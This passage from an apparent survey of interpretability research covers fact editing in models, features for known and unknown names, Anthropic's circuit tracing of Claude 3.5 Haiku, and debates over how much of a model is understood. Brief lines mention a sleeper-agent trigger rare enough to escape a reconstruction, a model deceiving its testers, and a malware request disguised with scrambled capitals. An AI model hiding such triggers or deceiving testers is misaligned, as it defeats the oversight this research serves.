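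Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh the additions of several others. The average success of edits made with ROME was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and this result fits that conjecture better than it fits their use of editing to confirm where facts are stored.

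Tracing still shows which vectors carry information about the answer during a run. A successful edit shows only that changing some parameters is enough to produce a new answer, so it is poor evidence that the old fact was stored in those parameters. Trying several layers is a better way to find a good one to edit than tracing the fact.

### Edits that do not carry through

Edited models often fail to make connections that a person would. Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would also expect to see it on a trip there. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. This is unsurprising because their edit takes effect when the neurons are active in the pattern for "Space Needle", and a prompt that begins with Seattle produces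 a different pattern. The reversal curse, described in the section on outputs, is a similar one-way link in facts learned by ordinary training.

Edited models also have trouble with questions that combine facts. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested them on a set of such questions called MQuAKE. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, for instance, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. The models could usually repeat the new fact but did very badly on questions that depended on it. One possible reason is that ROME chooses v\* to make the model write "Paris" next, and that vector may lack what later layers need to look up facts about Paris. An edited model may also add made-up details to the new fact, as with Curie's vaccine.

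### Making thousands of edits

Recent work has focused instead on making many edits to one model without ruining it. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers and can insert many facts at once. But according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that successive edits gradually degrade unrelated knowledge and general language ability.

AlphaEdit, published in 2025, tries to prevent this by changing only directions that existing knowledge does not use. If K₀ contains the activation patterns the editor wants to protect, AlphaEdit multiplies every change by a matrix P with PK₀ = 0, so the change has no effect on those patterns.

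In the three-neuron example, protecting Pike Place Market means leaving the first neuron's value unchanged. The third neuron has to supply the whole change, so its value goes from (0.5, 1) to (−2, 3.5). The Space Needle's output is still (1, 3.5) and the market's is still (1, 0). But any other tower that activates only the third neuron is now strongly linked to Paris. If the editor also protects other towers, only the sewing neuron can be changed. The Space Needle doesn't activate that neuron, so no edit can work.

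Real models have the same difficulty. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that existing knowledge typically uses every direction to some extent. AlphaEdit therefore treats the least-used directions as if they were unused, and each edit does a little damage. They measure this *leakage* as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖,

where Δ is the total change and V₀ contains the original outputs for the protected patterns. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT offers no such guarantee.

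Liu and colleagues' own method, BetaEdit, penalizes leakage and protects earlier edits along with the original knowledge. Protecting earlier edits also helps preserve the model's general abilities. They prove that this protection makes the total change to the matrix smaller, as long as successive edits do not oppose each other, because without it edits overlap and keep adding to the same directions. BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 successive edits on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. By that point, earlier methods had usually damaged the model badly and could hardly insert facts at all.

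*LOKI* (2026) chooses a layer to edit separately for each fact and needs no stored examples of the knowledge to protect. It reports gains of up to 14% over existing methods. The problem remains for some kinds of model. *ROSE* (2026), which edits models that process images as well as text, lists damage to new and old knowledge as a weakness of existing methods.

These advances mostly concern how many edits can be made to a model before it stops working well. BetaEdit's main tests measure whether the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and leaves other facts unchanged. A model could pass all three without changing its answers about anything that follows from the new fact.

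### Why models invent answers

Next-token prediction rewards a model for guessing. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". It has no useful information about anyone of that name, but in ordinary writing a sport nearly always comes next. When asked the same thing as a chat assistant, it responds with an apology that it cannot find a record of him. Fine-tuning trained it to decline, so it must have some way to distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't.

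Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of names in one group but not the other. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. The one for unknown names was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men", but not on LeBron James or "12 Angry Men".

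To test whether these features affected the answer, Ferrando and colleagues added the features' directions to the chat model's activations. With the unknown-name direction added, the smaller Gemma declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. These additions were about twice as large as the residual stream, so they show what the directions can do more clearly than how much they normally affect answers. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

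The same directions affect the third step of recall. Heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, which would make their attributes harder to extract. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not been fine-tuned for chat, so fine-tuning probably connected refusal to an existing signal instead of creating a new one.

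### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the tracing method described in the next section. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant. Features for familiar people and topics suppress the "can't answer" features. Michael Jordan's name activates these familiarity features, so Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. Claude declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin because his name doesn't activate them.

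When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan, and only strong interventions worked. The researchers have therefore probably found only part of the mechanism.

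This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the refusal, and Claude gave a plausible guess because it had no paper of his to recall.

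A signal about the answer itself would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in an earlier Gemma chat model, a feature that is also active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activation just before the reply identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to rely on, but the model answered all these questions instead of declining any, so some information about its likely errors went unused.

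### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

Suppose a prompt begins with the claim that engineers have moved the Space Needle to Portland, then continues "The Space Needle is in the city of". Heads that extract attributes can still contribute to "Seattle", while heads that copy from earlier text can contribute to "Portland". Both add to the same residual stream, and the city with the larger total is more likely to come next. If recall adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" and copying adds 4 to that of "Portland", and nothing else differs, "Seattle" has a 73% chance. If copying adds 6 instead, "Portland" has a 73% chance.

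When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, the training text affects which answer the model gives. In 2023 Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-2 and Pythia models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. How often the country and the false city had appeared in the training text strongly affected whether the model repeated the false city or gave the capital it had learned. The researchers also found individual attention heads that favoured one answer or the other. By changing the strength of a single head, they could raise the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88%.

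The balance between a fact stored in the parameters and a conflicting one in the prompt can also shift late in the network, as it did with the footballers' clubs in Walters and colleagues' study of search. Putting a correction in the prompt is therefore a simple alternative to editing the parameters, but it works only if the model gives the correction enough weight.

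## Tracing a whole computation in a production model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers suspected that a particular head, layer or direction mattered, and changed it to find out. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that doesn't require researchers to guess first which parts matter. It starts from a word the model is about to write and works back through the network to the prompt, listing the features that contributed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

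### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model. To trace how a feature there affects a feature in a later layer, a researcher has to follow the effect through the feed-forward layers in between, where it may spread over thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A *transcoder* uses a dictionary of features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

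Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ),
ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec,k→ℓ aₖ, summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, a_ℓ lists the activations of the features that read layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, plus a penalty of

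λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where dᵢ is feature i's output vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of active features.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer transformer and found that a replacement model with 10 million features picked the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder than a test on random text.

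### Drawing a graph and testing it

For each prompt they study, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They measure how far off the transcoder's prediction is at every layer and token, and add the difference back as an *error term*. They also copy the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original's run instead of recomputing them in the replacement. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

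With all of this fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_s→t,

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w_s→t is the strength of the connection. The input to t is the sum of all such effects. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 3.5, so the "Austin" feature is active. Setting "Texas" to zero would leave 1.5, which is still above the threshold, but setting it to −4 would give −0.5 and switch the feature off. In their experiments, the researchers often push features to a negative multiple of their usual activation in this way.

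The full set of effects makes up an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of what the graph explains. A person then labels the remaining features and groups related ones.

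The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activation of a group of features in the original model and checked whether the later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, Claude first works out that the state is Texas: "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", a memorised link between the two cities.

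When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers got stronger evidence by swapping features between prompts. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt and turned the Texas features down and the California features up. Claude answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed a larger change to the features. Claude's answer therefore depends on an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. The experiment does not measure how much the direct path normally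 contributes to the answer.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

Features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. Every later token can attend to the line break, so both candidate words were available throughout the second line.

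When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature from another poem, the line could end in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change at any other token did not affect the last word. The candidate end words also influenced earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which leads into a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them changed that part of the line to suit "habit".

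In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Claude end the next line with that word 70% of the time, so these features can determine the rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature is better evidence about ordinary writing, because that feature was already active before the researchers intervened. They found features for a coming rhyme in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude does not always choose the rhyme in advance, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words.

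### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 using two kinds of path in parallel. In one, features that respond to the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features that respond to the last digits lead to a feature for "6 plus 9", which leads to one for sums ending in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the only one that ends in 5 is 95.

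The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table. The network needs such entries because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, say u from the first and v from the second. If a single feature detected every pair that adds up to 5, then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) would both have to exceed its threshold. But u(1) + v(3) and u(2) + v(4) have the same combined total, so at least one of them would exceed the threshold too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore has to recognise particular pairs first and combine them in a later step.

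Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made Claude answer 98, which kept the rough size but had the last digit of 9 plus 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the rough path and left the last-digit path unchanged. The interventions confirm that the paths are largely separate, but the graph does not predict the exact wrong answer.

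When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, for the approximate sum and the last digit. Claude's training text contains many explanations of carrying but none of the method the network learned.

Claude also uses the "6 plus 9" feature outside arithmetic problems. The feature was active in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

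### Concepts shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and determined the word. The groups that seemed to be shared across languages contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three. Only ten were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

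The researchers then replaced each part of the computation separately.

| Features replaced | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

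Features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese prompts, so the three languages must share some mechanisms. But the synonym swap set the features to six times their natural activation, and it took effect only at about four times. The graph is also incomplete at the central step, because the "opposite" features seem to act by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, and the method cannot trace this.

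The shared features for largeness still connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English seems to be the default output language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

Jin and Harrasse (2026), in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, tested whether such sharing depends on training mostly on English. They studied four GPT-2-style models trained on five languages, with English making up from 20% to 90% of the text. For each transcoder feature, they measured how its activation was divided among the languages and calculated the entropy of that division, −Σ p log p, which ranges from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1.61 for one equally active in all five. Entropy rose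 sharply in the middle layers for every mixture, and in a Llama model with a billion parameters. A four-layer model showed no such rise. Sharing in the middle layers therefore does not require English to dominate the training data, though it may require a minimum number of layers.

### Where to break a line

To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to determine how many characters the current line contains, how many are allowed, and whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, with no information about their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model can adapt to any width from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

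In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so Claude has to start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the character count. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, then correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. Ten features represent the result, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. These features are points along a single curve. When the researchers averaged Claude's activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and the averages formed a twisting curve through those dimensions.

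The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which Claude represents similarly at each line break. If both numbers were angles on a circle, at 3 degrees per character, a count of 42 would be at 126 degrees and a width of 50 at 150. An attention head could turn the count forward by 24 degrees, so that the two angles match exactly when eight characters are left, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers along a straight line, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line.

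A single head leaves an ambiguity, as the match in this simplified version shows.

| Characters left | Head that matches at 11 left | Head that matches at 5 left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The first head cannot distinguish 5 characters left from 17, but the two heads together can. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude uses several such heads with different offsets. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the vectors for matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25, but it was close to 1 after one head's query and key matrices transformed them.

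Near the end of the network, Claude represents the space left and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test the account, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether Claude broke the line. Removing those dimensions made its predictions of line breaks much worse but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

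They also used the mechanism to interfere with Claude's predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes, where counting may need to start at the marker instead of the line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a new line, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

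Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to solve the problem with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They used the attribution graph to identify the right ones. But the graph split one curve into many separate features, which they call a "complexity tax", and they had to find the simpler description by hand.

Two later studies looked for the same geometry in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-breaking tests and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it does on them. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined how three Gemma and Qwen models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. It found similar curves when the value could be computed from the identity of nearby tokens,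 but more complicated or incoherent representations when the model had to combine information across positions. Having to combine information does not by itself rule out a clean curve, because a line's length also has to be added up across tokens.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs cover only a small part of the computation. Anthropic reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

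Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% led back to the prompt. Unusual text makes the problem much worse. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, almost every node on those tokens was an error term, and the researchers could not trace why Claude had refused.

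Copying the attention weights also hides part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, but not why a head attended to the earlier one, and finding that position is central to what an induction head does. When Claude is given three options for the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows it copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option. A July 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to explain attention weights through pairs of features, and Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find the heads that detect the end of a line.

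The graphs normally omit inactive features too, even though a model's answer can depend on a feature being switched off, as with the "can't answer" features in Claude. Transcoder features can also split, like sparse autoencoder features. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", they found no single feature that was active on all twelve.

### Replications and extensions

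Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Free software such as *circuit-tracer* and *CLT-Forge* (2026) now lets other groups train transcoders, draw graphs and run interventions on open models.

Tracing a mechanism that researchers already understand is a stricter check. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". These neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model. The resulting replacement model reached 59% token accuracy.

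The graph included features that respond just before the larger numbers in a series, including a date in Roman numerals, and unexpected features for odd and even numbers. The replication therefore found relevant parts of the computation, but it did not recover the known description, because the features did not work like the neurons. The most influential feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire had selected features using only the year 1711, so a comparison that works for all years may be spread over many narrow features that this graph did not include.

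Other groups have applied the method to different kinds of networks. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) recovered 82% to 89% of the original performance of a model trained on protein sequences. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced each of 32 feed-forward layers in an image generator with a transcoder. The altered model kept the overall composition and style of its pictures but lost fine detail.

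*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced how models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters use stored notes. The replacement for the smallest model gave the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. This can't be compared with the 50% for the 18-layer model, because that test left out the easy tokens. The study found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest model, and argued from the close match that a poor replacement could not be the reason. This argument works only if a replacement that gives the same outputs as the original also computes them in the same way.

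### Whether the replacement takes the same route

A replacement model could reach the same outputs as the original network by different steps. Suppose a network's first layer computes whether A and B are both true, and its second layer combines that result with C. When all three are true, a faithful transcoder has two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one first-layer feature for "A and B and C" that writes the outputs of both layers, so the graph would show one step where the network takes two. Training may encourage this because the predictions are just as accurate and having only one active feature lowers the sparsity penalty.

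*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this failure in a small logical network whose true computation is known. The transcoder rewrites multi-step chains as sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favour this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

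Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case of their own in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that a cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. Merging makes a graph easier to read, and it may be harmless if the later features only repeat the first. But a short path in a graph, such as the direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin", could come from the transcoder's merging rather than from Claude's computation.

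The main reply is that the researchers test their graphs on the original model. In the logical example, deleting the result of "A and B" after the first layer would change the network's final answer, while the replacement would predict no change. The Texas swap is a test of this kind. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" in Claude produced "Sacramento", which should not have happened if the "Texas" features had played no part in Claude's own computation.

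Such a test supports only the path it examines, and a graph contains far more connections than anyone checks. The experiments are also coarse, because they usually change a whole group of features at once, at whichever layers produce the largest effect, and keep the attention weights fixed. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the method holds the layers inside the altered range to the values that the graph assumes. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

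Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with the original model across pairs of features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of removing the first from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, so the graphs are least reliable for long chains of steps. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem.

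Even a sensible label does not show whether a feature affects a given answer. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner compared two features that were both active on "green" when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. When the question was about the colour code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

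They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to change an answer. When given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, it scored 0.457, on a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and random ordering averages 0.5. The score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the later features that each one connects to.

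## How much of a large model has been explained

Attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure depends on which prompts they tried and what they considered satisfying, so it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the share of a model that has been explained. Some measure how well a model performs when an explanation replaces its activations, and others measure how well written descriptions predict the activations. One could also count the behaviours that have a tested circuit, or ask whether an explanation is more useful than a simpler method. These measures can give very different results for the same model.

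### Performance kept, converted into training compute

Researchers can measure performance with little effort. They run the model with, for example, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations at one layer, and record how much the loss rises. They often report the result as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_replaced) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss when the activations are all set to zero.

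Suppose the original loss is 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 10, and using the reconstruction gives 2.2. The loss recovered is 7.8 / 8, or 97.5%. But a model with a whole layer's activations set to zero can hardly predict anything, so almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested asking instead how much training compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law provides an answer. With compute C divided in the best way between parameters and data, their fitted loss is approximately

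L = 1.69 + k / C^0.154,

where k is a constant and 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. The original model is 0.31 above this floor and the altered one is 0.51 above it. The compute therefore differs by a factor of (0.51 / 0.31)^(1/0.154), or about 25. A reconstruction that recovers 97.5% of the loss has reduced the model to the level of one trained with 4% of the compute.

The table repeats the calculation for other losses. Its last column uses Kaplan and colleagues' older law, in which the loss is proportional to C^−0.050 and has no floor.

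| Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute (Hoffmann) | Equivalent compute (Kaplan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.4% | 38% | 61% |
| 2.1 | 98.8% | 16% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 97.5% | 4% | 15% |
| 2.4 | 95% | 0.5% | 3% |

Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time, at a single layer, usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit of features requires several autoencoders at once, which can reduce performance further. Leo Gao, who later worked on the weight-sparse transformers, agreed that comparing with a zeroed layer gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda also agreed but said it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. The choice of curve matters because the same loss of 2.2 corresponds to 4% of the compute on one curve and 15% on the other,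 as the two compute columns show.

Neither version measures what share of the model's features a dictionary has found. Bushnaq noted that a dictionary with only half of the features, or a tenth, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Information that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0002. A sleeper agent's trigger could be that rare, so a reconstruction could omit it and still score almost perfectly.

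### Descriptions and circuits

A second copy of the model would recover 100% of the loss without explaining how the model works. Gao therefore proposed also measuring whether researchers can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to be active. If a feature is active only on text about Colorado, the description "places in the American West" is too broad and "Denver" is too narrow. Gao would judge a dictionary on both its reconstruction and its explanations, because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other.

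Neurons don't need to be reconstructed, so how well they are explained depends only on their descriptions. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by replacing a neuron's activations with estimates based on its description. A complete explanation would have to pass a harder version of this test, in which such estimates replace all the neurons at once and errors in one layer affect the next.

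Counting circuits requires a list of behaviours, and there is no natural way to draw one up. Naming the capitals of American states could count as one behaviour or fifty. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that look manageable and publish the ones they solve, so the published circuits are not a fair sample. Researchers could get a fairer figure by taking a random sample of what people ask a model to do and counting their failures. Even then, they would have to decide when a circuit is good enough, and the score of GPT-2's name-choosing circuit varies greatly with how researchers test it.

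### Estimates from 90% to under 0.01%

The lowest published estimate is that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies mathematical ways to explain neural networks, gave this figure in response to Cammarata's essay. He added that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

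Cammarata, by contrast, estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These figures probably don't measure the same thing. *Media Monitor* quotes Hilton's figure without a unit. If the unit is parameters, 0.01% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 160 million, which is more than the total in GPT-2 small, about 124 million. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small covers one kind of sentence and leaves the feed-forward layers unexplained. So if "understood" means that someone has worked out what a parameter contributes and how it combines with the rest, Hilton's figure is plausible and may even be too high.

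Cammarata's figure can still be right, because it concerns what individual neurons respond to, not how they work together. A full list of parts can be far from an explanation of behaviour. Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the worm does and why. Henry (2026) uses this example in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* to argue that incomplete understanding is normal in a young field.

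Cammarata puts little weight on a single score, and included one because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without a rough number. The score also depends on the tools used. His tool at first attributed some unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text. inneratom-ai, whose study counted the neurons that models need for each token, plans to test the 90% claim with its own labelling study.

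The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. The gap may widen as models grow, because they develop kinds of reasoning that nobody can yet trace. The survey lists incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling the methods as open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current methods can catch failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model deceiving its testers. They give no percentage for how much of a model has been explained, and propose judging interpretability claims on five dimensions instead of by a single score.

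### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

An incomplete explanation can still be valuable if it lets people do something that simpler methods can't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to prefer this test after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had improved the autoencoders' reconstruction scores, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody knew what a smaller error implied. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the team couldn't tell from an imperfect score what the autoencoders were useful for.

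They learned more by testing the autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that works only because of a quirk in the training examples. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to avoid such quirks and so do better on unfamiliar kinds of request. "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks", published in 2025 by János Kramár and his colleagues on the team, reported that classifiers with about 20 features could fit the training examples but did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of request.

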